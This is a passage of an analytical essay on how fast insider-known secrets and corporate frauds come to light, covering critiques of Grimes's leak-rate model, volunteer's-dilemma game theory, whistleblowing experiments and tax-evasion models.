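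For small groups, the average number of leaks a year is almost the same as the chance of at least one leak in a year. If 5,000 people each have a yearly leak rate of 4.09 in a million, the average is 0.0205 and the chance is 0.0202. For 411,000 people, the average is 1.68 and the chance is only 0.81. A Poisson process requires the average. Using it brings the supposed moon hoax to a 95% chance of exposure after about 1.8 years, whereas using the chance gives 3.68 years. The simple model at the start of this section also gives about 1.8 years.

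Because φ cannot exceed 1, adding people eventually stops making a difference. Even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, the chance of exposure under the 2016 formula would take three years to reach 95%. Grimes counted 714,000 people for a supposed plot to suppress a cure for cancer, 74% more than for the moon hoax, yet his time to exposure falls by only 14%, to 3.17 years. With a plain additive rate, it would fall by 42%, to about one year.

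The limit also depends on the unit of time, although it shouldn't. In a follow-up on the pandemic, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used almost the same leak rate but expressed it per week. He calculated that a plot among 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. The yearly version of the formula gives about 160 weeks for the same group.

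The mistake makes secrets look safer than the model implies, so correcting it doesn't make a moon hoax more plausible. The mistake also makes little difference for a fraud with 50 insiders, where the two versions of φ are practically equal. The problem with applying the model to companies is the leak rate.

### Why his leak rate does not fit companies

At 4.09 leaks per million people per year, 50 insiders would keep a secret for about 4,900 years on average. Ross calculated that 100 people would have only a 4% chance of exposure in the first century and would need about 7,327 years to reach 95%. He concluded that the model cannot be used to rule out small conspiracies. Grimes wrote that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but he counted a conspiracy as untenable once its chance of exposure passed just 5%. At his rate, 1,000 people would take about 170 years to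 reach a 50% chance of exposure.

The rate is so low because Grimes divided each leak among far more people than can have known. For PRISM he used the entire staff of the NSA. For Tuskegee he used the modern officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, though the study had belonged to its much smaller venereal disease division. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called these numbers guesswork and suggested that hundreds of people, or even tens, might have known about PRISM. The estimated leak rate changes in proportion:

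| People who knew about PRISM | Leak rate per person per year | Average time 50 insiders would keep a secret |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0004% | 4,900 years |
| 300 | 0.04% | 49 years |
| 30 | 0.4% | 5 years |

Grimes says he chose the largest plausible headcounts because they produce a low leak rate, which favours the conspiracy theories, and he wanted to show that the theories fail even so. That is a reasonable way to argue against a moon hoax, but it makes his leak rate closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. Anyone who uses it to predict how long a company can hide a fraud will get an answer that is far too long.

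The same headcount problem arises when Grimes applies the leak rate. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022), the most detailed critique of the model, objects that NASA could have limited knowledge of a hoax to perhaps a few hundred people. With 300 people and Grimes's leak rate, a 95% chance of exposure would take about 2,400 years. But this calculation corrects the headcount for NASA and not the one for the NSA, which was used to estimate the leak rate. If the same share of NSA staff had known about PRISM, only about 22 people would have known, and the leak rate would be about 1,400 times higher. A 95% chance of exposing the moon hoax would then again take less than two years.

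Grimes in effect measured leaks per employee, not leaks per informed insider. His results hold if the share of staff who know is similar in the real cases and the supposed hoaxes. Nobody has shown that it is, and there is good reason to doubt it, because scientific articles described the Tuskegee study, one of the real cases, while it was still going on.

Grimes later replied to the objection that only a few members of an organisation might know. He argued that medical researchers check one another's findings, so a small group could not deceive the rest for long and all the relevant experts would have to be complicit. Hagen doubts that such checking is reliable even in science. Grimes's argument is weaker still for a company, because rivals cannot inspect its ledgers and it can divide the work so that few employees see the whole fraud.

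The count of people who know, n, has to include those who found out about a secret without taking part in it. The philosopher M Dentith, whose criticism Hagen discusses, objected that none of the three secrets came out through a conspirator. Whitehurst had taken no part in the fraud he found in his laboratory, and Buxtun was a worried official. Hagen answered that all three people who exposed the secrets nevertheless worked inside the institutions concerned. A count of participants alone would have left out these informed insiders.

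### A leak rate for companies

The leak rate can also be estimated from how quickly frauds are discovered. Suppose that half are discovered within 12 months, roughly the median that investigators report for known frauds against employers, and that 50 insiders know about each. If frauds were discovered only through insiders, (1 − p)^50 would equal 0.5. This gives a leak rate, p, of about 1.4% per person per year, more than 3,000 times Grimes's figure.

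The estimate of 1.4% per insider per year depends on the assumption that there were 50 insiders. With 5 insiders it would be 13%, and with 500 it would be 0.14%. The time to discovery determines only the group's combined rate, about 0.7 leaks per year. The 1.4% is therefore not evidence that larger groups leak sooner, because it was calculated by assuming that they do.

The estimate is also too high because wrongdoing can be discovered in ways other than through insiders. Employees' tips exposed about 24% of the cases in the ACFE survey. If each route uncovers cases at a constant rate, its share of the discoveries equals its share of the overall discovery rate. The leak rate is then 24% of the first figure, or about 0.33%.

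Undiscovered frauds lower the estimate again. Suppose that only a third of frauds come to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for large companies, and that the rest end quietly because the culprit stops or moves on. If both endings happen at a steady rate, a fraud is at any time twice as likely to end quietly as to be discovered. Discovered frauds are then short partly because many frauds end quietly before they can be discovered. Under these assumptions, the true rate of discovery is only a third of what the 12-month median suggests.

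| Assumptions, with 50 informed insiders | Leak rate per person per year | Chance that any of the 50 leaks within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders are the only route, and every fraud comes out | 1.4% | 50% |
| Employees' tips account for 24% of discoveries | 0.33% | 15% |
| Only a third of frauds are ever discovered as well | 0.11% | 5% |

The last row is a rough guide at best, because it combines the estimate of one third, which comes from securities fraud at large listed companies, with two figures that come mostly from theft. Still, 0.11% is about 270 times Grimes's rate, and a realistic figure for companies is probably between 0.1% and 1% if about 50 people know.

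### Secrets that never came out

Grimes's calibration has the same selection problem as the fraud statistics, since all three of his secrets came out. Hagen, building on the work of the philosopher David Coady, regards this as a basic flaw. Robbins makes a similar complaint and adds that the sample contains no small groups of 10 or 20 people, which matters because such groups may be common in corporate fraud.

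The size of the bias depends on how unusual the exposed cases were. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. If PRISM was instead one of many similar programmes, each with only a 10% chance of exposure within six years, the estimated leak rate would be between six and seven times lower. We can't tell from a secret's exposure after six years whether exposure by then was typical or a fluke.

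Grimes accepted that his choice of cases might make the leak rate too high, but replied that his inflated headcounts make it too low, probably by more. He also pointed out that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. His point about headcounts is plausible. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the headcount alone made the rate 100 times too low, which would outweigh a sevenfold bias in the other direction. The Watergate example is weak evidence because it is also a secret that was exposed, so it has the same selection problem as his other cases.

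Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years rather than 25. Grimes counted from 1947, when he thought the study became unethical, but the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932. Hagen is right about the dates, but correcting them changes the results only modestly. The leak rate for Tuskegee falls to about 2.6 in a million, and at that rate the moon hoax would last about 4.6 years by Grimes's formula.

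Hagen goes further and argues that if 6,700 people could keep one secret for 40 years, nobody can dismiss a claim that another secret of similar size has lasted as long. But a single precedent proves only that such secrecy is possible, and a company's managers would want to know how often it happens. Hagen himself also rejects the figure of 6,700.

### Insiders who do not act independently

The simple formula multiplies the chances of silence together, which is correct only if each insider's silence is independent of the others'. Grimes defended the assumption by pointing out that Poisson statistics work for separate events such as cars arriving at a traffic light. But employees of one company work under the same managers, hear the same warnings and know what happened to the last person who complained, so their decisions to stay silent are less likely to be independent than the arrivals of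 cars.

Each additional insider raises the chance of a leak by less when insiders share a company culture, even if the average leak rate stays the same. Suppose every insider has a 2% leak rate in half of all companies, while in the other half management has used fear or rewards to keep everyone completely silent. The average leak rate is still 1%.

| Informed insiders | Chance of a leak in a year, if every company has a rate of 1% | The same, if half have 2% and half have zero |
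|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

With ten insiders the difference is negligible. With 500, fraud in an open company is almost certain to come out within the year, while fraud in a silent company is no more likely to come out than with ten. Real companies are less extreme, but whenever leak rates vary between companies, a formula that uses the average rate will overstate how likely large groups are to leak.

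Each person may also become less willing to speak up as more people know, in which case p depends on n. Grimes acknowledged that p probably varies a great deal between conspiracies, depending on how invested people are in them, and suggested that simulations of interacting individuals might capture this better than his formula.

The leak rate can also change for everyone at once. Grimes expected that if conspirators started to disappear, those who remained would panic. In a company, a milder event such as a round of redundancies or a police visit may give dozens of insiders a reason to talk in the same week, after years in which none of them had one. A constant yearly rate describes the average over such a history but would poorly predict leaks in any particular year.

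### Leaks that nobody believes

A leak exposes a fraud only if someone outside takes it seriously. Grimes assumed that any leak is enough, but his own cases show otherwise. As Hagen recounts, Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but this had little effect. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who worked at the NSA, also spoke out about its surveillance years before Snowden did, and the authorities prosecuted Drake. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where they failed because he brought proof.

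The other two secrets also survived early leaks. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A group of African-American professionals, one of them a Public Health Service employee, sent the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* an editorial condemning the study, but nothing happened. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI, who ignored them.

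Grimes counted the years until the first successful leak, so his p measures how often people expose a secret, not how often they talk about it. This partly answers Robbins's objection that people gossip more than such a low rate implies. If an employee tells her husband about false invoices but the fraud stays hidden, her disclosure doesn't count towards p.

The model can account for disbelief by multiplying the leak rate p by b, the share of leaks that outsiders believe and act on. With a leak rate of 1% and one leak in ten believed, 100 insiders have about a 10% chance of exposing the fraud within a year, the same as ten insiders whom everyone believes. Insiders with documents add more to the risk of exposure than insiders with only a story, because they are more likely to be believed. A company that cannot keep its staff from learning of the fraud may therefore still be able to reduce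 the risk by limiting their access to evidence.

Having more insiders can also help an accusation to be believed. Suppose that the press or a regulator acts only once a second insider has independently confirmed the first one's account. If each insider has a 1% chance of speaking within a year, the chance that at least two do so is 0.4% in a group of ten and 26% in a group of 100. The larger group is then about 60 times as likely to expose the fraud, compared with between six and seven times as likely when one leak is enough.

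## Why each insider may speak less when many know

The calculations so far assume that each insider decides whether to talk without thinking about the others. But if a hundred employees know about a fraud and each leaves the reporting to the others, the fraud may continue.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a simple game and links it to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists had observed. In a fraud, the players are the n insiders who know about it. Each decides whether to report it without knowing what the others will do, and one report is enough to expose it. If anyone reports, every insider gains a benefit b, such as a clear conscience or a job at a company that is no longer heading for collapse. Whoever reports also incurs a loss c, such as the risk of dismissal. Because b is larger than c, an insider would report if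 she knew she was the only one.

The game has stable outcomes in which one particular insider reports and the rest stay silent, but nothing in it determines who that person is. If the insiders are alike and cannot talk to each other, the natural solution is that each reports with the same probability, q. An insider compares two options:

- If she reports, she gains b − c for certain.
- If she stays silent, she gains b unless all n − 1 others also stay silent, so on average she gains b × [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)].

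If reporting were clearly better, everyone would report, and she could save the cost by staying silent. If silence were clearly better, nobody would report, and she would do better to report. In equilibrium the two options must therefore be worth the same, which requires:

(1 − q)^(n−1) = c/b

Each insider then reports with probability q = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody reports is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows the results when the cost of reporting is half the benefit.

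| Informed insiders | Chance that a given insider reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 49% |
| 500 | 0.14% | 50% |

In this game, adding insiders makes exposure less likely. Each insider must be indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b, however many there are. The chance that everyone stays silent is c/b multiplied by any one insider's chance of silence. As the group grows, that insider's chance of silence approaches 100%, so the chance that everyone stays silent rises toward c/b.

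The chance of silence can therefore never exceed c/b. If c is a tenth of b, the chance of silence rises from 1% with two insiders to 8% with ten, and stays below 10% with any number. Most of that increase comes from the first few extra insiders. In this model, going from 50 insiders to 500 barely changes the chance of silence.

The insiders do not gain from relying on each other either, because each gets b − c on average, the same as she would by always reporting.

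### What the result depends on

The least realistic assumption is that every insider would report if she were the only one who knew. Many employees would not, because some would lose their jobs if the fraud came out and others took part in it. Changing this assumption can reverse the result.

The game also assumes that the insiders know how many others know. An insider's decision depends on how many others she believes know, which may be far from the true number. If 50 accountants have each noticed the false entries but each thinks she is the only one, none of them will stay silent because she expects another to speak.

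In the model, everyone also decides once, at the same moment. A real fraud may last for years, so an insider can wait to see whether a colleague reports it. Each month without an investigation suggests that nobody has, which should make her more inclined to report it herself, but it may also persuade her that her colleagues see nothing wrong. And because internal reports are usually confidential, she may wrongly believe that somebody has already made one.

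Finally, the insiders cannot talk freely with each other. Diekmann concluded that the game gives a definite answer about what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely. Two accountants who trust each other could agree which of them will go to the auditors, but raising the subject with the wrong colleague may be as dangerous as reporting the fraud.

*Let George Do It*, a later paper on the same game, points out that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome this kind of free riding. The game's prediction therefore needs testing with real people.

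### Larger groups in the laboratory

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, had participants play the game in groups of various sizes. As the theory predicts, each person volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups produced at least one volunteer more often, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

They explain the difference by allowing for some randomness in people's choices. In equilibrium, each person's chance of volunteering falls almost to zero in a large group. If people sometimes volunteer on impulse or misjudge the odds, that chance does not fall as far, and a large group has many people who might volunteer.

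In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) studied when a group does worse than one person. He ran an experiment with 378 participants at the University of Hamburg. Each decision-maker had €10 and could pay €3 to make sure that a recipient who had nothing received €5. One, two or three people could pay, and a single payment was enough.

Participants paid 56% of the time when they were alone, 43% when two people could pay and 36% when three could. If people decided independently at these average rates, the recipient would still get the money more often as the group grew, from 56% of the time with one decision-maker to 68% with two and 74% with three.

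These averages combine groups that behaved differently. Campos-Mercade called participants "moral" if they had paid when alone in the first part of the experiment. He then put everyone into pools of six and told them how many members of their pool had paid. The table shows how often the moral participants paid after learning this.

| People who could pay | Pools with few moral members (average 1.5 of 6) | Pools with mostly moral members (average 5.1 of 6) |
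|---|---|---|
| One | About 85% | About 85% |
| Two | 69% | 52% |
| Three | 60% | 40% |

Participants who would have paid if nobody else could relied more on others when the others seemed reliable. They apparently cared about the recipient just as much, since they paid equally often in both kinds of pool when nobody else could.

In the last part, participants chose in advance what to do for each possible number of moral people in the pool of six. If all six were moral, the recipient was 18 percentage points less likely to get the money with two decision-makers than with one, and 9 points less likely with three. If five were moral, a group did about as well as one person. If only one was moral, the recipient was 19 points more likely to get the money with two decision-makers than with one, and 29 points more likely with three.

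In the all-moral pools, the group's disadvantage was smaller with three people than with two, whereas Diekmann's game predicts a larger one. This is weak evidence, because Campos-Mercade did not set out to compare groups of two and three, but it is consistent with what Goeree and colleagues found.

Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 earlier studies of whether bystanders helped someone in need. The person was more likely to get help from a lone bystander in 32 of them and from a group in 48. A lone bystander tended to do better only where more than about 80% of people helped when alone. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, as he acknowledges. If a study overestimates how often people help when alone, it also overestimates the advantage of a lone bystander over a group. His own experiment avoids this problem because it measured the two with separate decisions.

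He applied the result to whistleblowing. He expects several witnesses to be more likely than one to report wrongdoing if few employees are willing to face retaliation, and less likely if most are. Most companies probably have few such employees, since employees exposed only a small minority of the known frauds at large American companies, even though several usually knew about each fraud.

### Who stops reporting when others could

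*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment designed around whistleblowing. One participant, the proposer, divided a pot of money among several others. The proposer and either one or two insiders knew the size of the pot. The outsiders did not, but they could reject an offer that seemed unfair. An insider could pay to reveal the size of the pot.

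If the pot was large, a proposer could offer the outsiders little and let them think the pot was small. An insider gained no money by telling them the truth, so only concern for the outsiders could explain why anyone did. If the pot was small, the insiders had a financial reason to reveal its size, because a fair offer could look stingy and the outsiders might reject it at the insiders' expense.

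When only one insider could speak, close to 60% of insiders did so, whether the pot was large or small. When a second insider could also speak, the share who spoke fell to 20% for the large pot but did not fall for the small one.

If the two insiders decided independently, these rates imply that the outsiders' chance of learning the truth about a large pot fell from 60% with one insider to 36% with two. For a small pot, a second insider would have raised the chance from 60% to 84%. The effect of adding an insider therefore depended on why people spoke.

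The volunteer's dilemma does not easily explain this result. In that game, players stay silent out of self-interest, each hoping that someone else will pay the cost of speaking. Insiders with a financial motive could have left that cost to someone else, since only one insider needed to speak, but they did not. The insiders who held back were those whose motive for speaking was to help others. Some of them may have felt less responsible because a second person knew, rather than calculating that the other person would speak.

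The difference matters for large groups because an insider who is counting on others will speak if she learns that they won't, but one who no longer feels responsible may still stay silent. Campos-Mercade notes that nobody in a group will act if the mere presence of others makes each person's concern too weak to outweigh the burden of acting. This seems to be rare, since someone in the groups helped in all but 2 of 91 bystander studies.

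In *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (2016), an earlier version of the work, Grimm, Choo and colleagues concluded that policymakers need not worry about free riding among insiders who expect to gain from a report. But the insiders with a financial motive in this experiment were revealing that an offer was fair, not accusing anyone. An employee who reports her managers for money faces anger and retaliation that these participants did not face.

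The SEC pays whistleblowers only for original information, so an insider who waits for a colleague to report may lose the reward. The benefit of a report is then no longer the same for everyone, and insiders have more reason to hurry when more colleagues know. Rewards may therefore still have the effect that Grimm and colleagues expect, but for a different reason. If most whistleblowers act mainly from conscience, however, as the 30 well-known cases suggest, the fall from 60% to 20% may be closer to what happens in companies.

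### Open secrets at work

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that people speak less about what their colleagues also know. It surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, and reported two experiments, one in a laboratory with 163 students and one that presented 440 working adults in the United States with a hypothetical situation.

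In all three studies, people were less willing to raise an issue with management if they thought others knew about it too. This remained true after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they expected it to make a difference, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from the university where two of the researchers worked. Fear and resignation therefore do not seem to explain the whole effect.

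Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's colleagues got on well with their managers, and their results supported this. An employee can more easily leave the matter to a colleague the boss listens to. In a fraud, employees might stay silent because they assume that the finance director's trusted deputy, who also knows, will deal with it.

The three studies covered work problems and ideas in general, not only wrongdoing. They also measured how willing each person was to speak, not whether management heard about the problem. If ten people know and each is half as willing to speak as a lone insider would be, management is still more likely to find out. Hussain and colleagues argue that managers can stay unaware of problems that everyone below them knows about. That would require each person's willingness to fall by much more than half.

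Managers may react differently to a large group than other employees do. *The More the Merrier* describes a study in which 228 American employees recalled misconduct by a colleague in the past year and rated how entitled they had felt to raise it, on a scale from 1 to 7. With each extra member of the work group, the rating fell by about 0.02 points among employees without subordinates and rose by about the same amount among managers. The estimated difference between a group of 10 and a group of 30 is therefore about 0.4 points for both.

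People who felt more entitled to speak were more likely to have told somebody. But group size had no direct effect on whether people did so, and any indirect effect through the feeling of entitlement was modest. The study measured group size by counting everyone in the work group (13 people on average), not only those who knew about the misconduct. It treated telling an uninvolved colleague as breaking one's silence, although that would not be detection.

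If an employee steals from the company, a manager who feels more responsible in a large team could make up for the others' silence. This is less likely to help when the company itself commits the fraud, because the managers may be running it. That leaves the other employees, who felt less entitled to speak in large groups.

### Hotline reports and company size

Hotline statistics seem to offer a much larger test. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and reporting software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that employees use them. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees.

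Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees had a median of 3.27. In every larger size group, the median stayed between 0.85 and 1.37 from 2022 to 2025. At first sight, employees of small organisations seem two to four times as willing to speak up.

Much of this gap may come from how NAVEX chose its sample, which included only organisations with at least 10 reports in the year. A company with 200 employees therefore had to receive at least 5 reports per 100 employees to appear, while a company with 20,000 needed only 0.05. The sample leaves out small companies where few people report and keeps almost all large ones.

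If companies of different sizes record reports differently, that could also look like a difference in employees' willingness to speak. Organisations that logged reports from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, while those that logged only hotline and web reports had a median of 1.06.

In NAVEX's data, companies with more than 2,500 employees have similar reporting rates per employee, so a company with 100,000 employees receives far more reports in total than one with 5,000. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, each person's chance of reporting falls almost in inverse proportion to the group's size, so the expected number of reports hardly changes. The data don't refute the model, though, because a large company has many separate incidents, each with its own few witnesses, and NAVEX does not record how many people knew about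 each one.

The reports also provide little evidence about corporate fraud, because only 2.3% concerned accounting, auditing or financial reporting. That is about one such report a year for every 1,400 employees. Complaints about incivility at work were more than three times as common.

### When a second witness helps

If an employee accuses her managers on her own, they may deny everything and call her a troublemaker. If three colleagues say the same, the accusation is harder to dismiss, and the company can hardly get rid of all four without attracting attention. Each insider can therefore be more willing to speak when more people know, provided she expects others to support her.

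The protection would matter a lot, because retaliation is hard to prove afterwards. In NAVEX's data, investigators confirmed only 16% of complaints about retaliation, while the median organisation confirmed 44% of its reports overall.

Suppose that the cost to each reporter halves with every additional person who reports. In the earlier example, the cost is half the benefit for a single reporter, so it becomes a quarter for each of two and an eighth for each of three. Solving the game again gives these results:

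| Informed insiders | Chance that nobody reports, fixed cost | The same, if each extra reporter halves the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 20% |
| 10 | 46% | 23% |
| Very many | 50% | 25% |

Mutual protection cuts the risk that everyone stays silent by about half, but that risk still rises as the group grows. It falls with group size only if the harm to each reporter drops much more steeply as others report. For example, if the harm to a lone reporter is a fifth of the benefit and each additional reporter divides it by five again, a group of ten is less likely to stay silent than a group of two, though the chance is below 1% for both.

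If the press or a regulator will act only on two matching accounts, large groups of independent insiders are much more dangerous to a company than small ones. But when insiders consider what the others will do, this requirement can also make silence stable. An employee who expects nobody else to speak would suffer the full consequences of reporting and achieve nothing, so she stays silent, and so does everyone else. In Diekmann's game this could not last, because one insider acting alone could have ended the fraud.

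To break this silence, insiders have to find each other and agree to speak together. The employees who shared an SEC award for jointly reporting their employer did this. In a larger group, each insider has more colleagues she might trust, but also more who might warn management. Ten employees in one office who have known each other for years are probably more likely to expose a company's wrongdoing than 50 who have never met.

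If one participant in the wrongdoing confesses, the others may face prosecution without any credit for coming forward. Each additional person who could confess makes waiting riskier, so a participant may become more willing to talk as the number of insiders grows.

### When more insiders make a report more likely

Campos-Mercade's model combines the two opposing effects. He divides people into those who would report if nobody else could and those who never would. The table uses his formula to show the chance that at least one person reports a fraud, with the cost of reporting again set at half the benefit to a willing insider.

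| Informed insiders | All are willing to report alone | Half are willing | 10% are willing | 1% are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 58% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 54% | 54% | 54% | 10% |
| 50 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 39% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If willing insiders are rare, each of them reports because she cannot count on there being another. The chance of a report then follows the formula for independent leaks. With 1% willing, for example, 50 insiders give a 39% chance, the same as in the simplest model with a 1% leak rate. Once the group is large enough to contain other willing people, the willing insiders start to rely on each other and the chance levels off. This happens when more than 7 people know if 10% are willing, and when more than 69 know if 1% are willing. With 1% willing, 500 insiders give a 50% chance of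 a report, compared with 99% under the independent formula.

As the number of insiders grows, the chance of a report levels off at 1 − c/b, so a higher cost of reporting relative to its benefit lowers the limit. If the cost is 90% of the benefit, the limit is only 10%. If 10% of insiders are also willing to report, the chance of a report rises from 10% with one insider to 19% with two, but falls back to 11% with ten. Harsh retaliation can therefore make a larger group less likely to report even when few of its members would report if they were the only insider. The fall that Choo and colleagues observed also fits the model if the willing insiders in their experiment thought the cost was about 80% of the benefit.

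In real groups, the chance of exposure probably levels off less sharply than the table suggests, because larger groups in the laboratory produced a volunteer more often than the theory predicts. No study has measured the whole curve inside companies. Most likely, the chance of exposure rises with the first insiders and then rises more slowly than the independent formula implies. It probably falls only where most insiders would have spoken if they alone had known, or where the harm to an insider from speaking is almost as great as the benefit.

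For a given number of insiders, the risk of exposure can also vary greatly depending on whether each believes that others know. If fifty employees discuss a fraud openly, each can leave it to the other 49 to report it. If each had instead discovered it alone and told nobody, each would think that exposing it was up to her.

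## What it costs to keep many insiders silent

A company that commits fraud cannot count on every insider leaving it to someone else to report. It may have to give insiders a reason to keep quiet, and if it pays each of them, the total cost grows with the number who know. Economists who study tax evasion have worked out when that cost becomes too large.

In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much* (2015; final version in *Economica*, 2016), Kleven, Kreiner and Saez wanted to explain why large firms report wages honestly even though tax offices rarely audit them and fines are low. They cite American data in which people evade tax on 56% of income that nobody else reports to the authorities, but on less than 5% of income where employers, banks or others report most of it.

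The low figure is puzzling because an employer and an employee could both gain by lying about her pay. Suppose she earns $40,000 and the tax rate is 30%. If both tell the tax office that she earned nothing, they save $12,000 in tax, which they can split by adjusting her wage. The tax office compares their reports and audits the firm if they differ, so the two only have to report the same amount.

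In the model, everyone at the firm agrees on the wages to pay and the wages to report. The tax office can uncover the scheme only if one of them later shows it the true records, which are enough to prove all of it. If everyone could make a binding promise of silence, the firm would report no wages. In practice, somebody may break the promise, whether by accident, out of resentment or for a reward.

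### Accidents and grievances

Let p be the chance that any one employee reveals the records, perhaps because she has quarrelled with her boss, has moral objections or mistakenly shows them to an inspector. Kleven and colleagues assume that employees act independently, so with N employees the chance of exposure is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. After exposure, the firm and its staff owe the evaded tax plus a fine equal to a share θ of that tax.

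Each dollar of evaded tax therefore saves one dollar but costs 1 + θ dollars if somebody talks. Evasion no longer pays once

(1 + θ) × [1 − (1 − p)^N] ≥ 1, or equivalently (1 − p)^N ≤ θ/(1 + θ).

The table uses this condition to calculate how many employees it takes to make cheating unprofitable.

| Fine, as a share of the evaded tax | Chance of exposure at which cheating stops paying | Employees needed if p is 1% | Employees needed if p is 0.1% |
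|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 179 | 1,791 |
| 50% | 67% | 110 | 1,099 |
| 100% | 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 200% | 33% | 41 | 406 |

Kleven and colleagues explain honest tax reporting without many audits by arguing that even a small fine is enough to deter evasion in a large firm. The firm pays its tax because it expects that somebody would reveal the evasion, so no leak has to happen. The number of insiders therefore affects which frauds begin as well as which are detected.

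The model covers a single period, but cheating is riskier over several. If one leak lets the tax office recover five years of tax, each year's evasion stays at risk of detection for five years. With a yearly leak rate of 1% and a fine of 100%, 14 informed employees are then enough to deter evasion, instead of 69.

Kleven and colleagues also consider a firm where each employee knows only whether her own pay has been misreported, instead of knowing about all the cheating. The firm can then misreport some employees' pay and report the rest honestly. If everyone earns the same, p is 1% and the fine is 100%, the firm gains most by misreporting the pay of 31 employees. It could misreport the pay of up to 68 and still expect a profit, but each additional employee puts the gains from all the others at risk. In practice, wages differ, so the model predicts that firms will misreport the pay of their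 highest-paid staff, where each secret saves the most tax.

### Paying people to talk

A reward can break the agreement to stay silent even if nobody has a grievance or makes a mistake. Suppose each employee would owe $10,000 in tax and fines if the scheme were discovered, and the tax office pays an informant 10% of everything it recovers.

In a firm of five, the informant would earn $5,000 and owe $10,000, so she does better to stay silent. In a firm of 20, she would still owe $10,000 but would earn $20,000, because the reward grows with the size of the scheme. No evasion can last if the number of people involved, N, is greater than 1/δ, where δ is the informant's share of the recovered money. The limit is ten people at a share of 10%, and six at 15%, the lowest share that the American tax authority's reward programme offers for large cases.

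The limit of 1/δ assumes that the gains are spread evenly. Employees with little to hide risk little by informing, so the lowest-paid are the most tempted. To keep them silent, the firm would have to give them a larger share of the proceeds. In many corporate frauds, ordinary staff get nothing and would owe nothing, so only loyalty, fear or the prospect of losing their jobs keeps them from informing.

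Kleven and colleagues accept that informing harms the informant, who may lose her job, have to look for another and come into conflict with coworkers. In the example, if these losses come to $150,000, the reward exceeds them only in a firm with more than 160 employees, rather than more than ten. Retaliation therefore raises the number of people who can safely know about the fraud. If the size of the fraud is fixed, the reward cannot make up for a large enough loss, however many people know.

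### Why records matter

An employee who accuses her boss of hiding wages can prove it with the payroll list. Kleven and colleagues argue that large firms need accurate books to measure profit, plan production and borrow money. A firm can prepare false books for the tax office, but it still has to use the true ones every day, and many employees see them. By contrast, a family business that trades in cash may keep no written records.

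Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of reporting tax evasion, and the tax office acts on every report that comes with records but on only one in ten of those without. The effective leak rate without records is then 0.1%. With a 100% fine, a firm of 70 with good records pays its tax, while a firm of 200 whose employees all know about the cheating but can't prove it keeps cheating.

Some corporate frauds leave better evidence than others. A company that inflates its profits usually still keeps a record of the real figures, because managers need them to run the business. A cash bribe leaves no such record, so ten people who know about one may be less dangerous to the company than a single accountant with a copy of the real figures.

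### Tax evasion and firm size

The evidence on firm size fits the model. Danish researchers audited a random sample of firms and found much less evasion at firms with more employees. The audits detected an evasion rate of 4.7% among firms with no employees, but Kleven and colleagues think the true rate was much higher, because auditors miss much of the evasion in small businesses.

Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías (2020), in *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll Tax Compliance*, studied firms in Mexico that registered their workers but under-reported their wages. They compared the wages firms reported to the social security agency with those in a household survey, where respondents had less reason to lie. The gap was large, though smaller in larger firms.

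Neither comparison isolates the risk of a leak, because large firms also have better books, more dealings with banks and more attention from inspectors. The Danish audits started from a random sample, which avoids studying only known offenders, but a large firm may hide its evasion better. Kleven and colleagues note that companies tend to evade profit tax through shelters that only a few accountants understand.

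A Mexican pension reform tests a different part of the model. From 1997, younger workers' pensions depended more closely on the wages their employers declared, so under-reporting reduced those pensions. The link changed less for older workers. Kumler and colleagues found that under-reporting fell for younger workers relative to older ones. The reform did not change how many people at a firm knew their own wages, but it gave more of them a reason to object. This comparison is more convincing than the one between large and small firms because it does not depend on firm size.

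### Customers as informants in São Paulo

The Brazilian state of São Paulo recruited informants outside the firm. Customers who asked for a receipt got a tax rebate and tickets in a monthly lottery. They could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not.

A shop that offered customers a discount for their silence would have to tell each of them that it was evading tax, as Naritomi (2019) points out in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*. Offering hush money therefore increases the number of people who know, which makes it a poor way to silence a large group.

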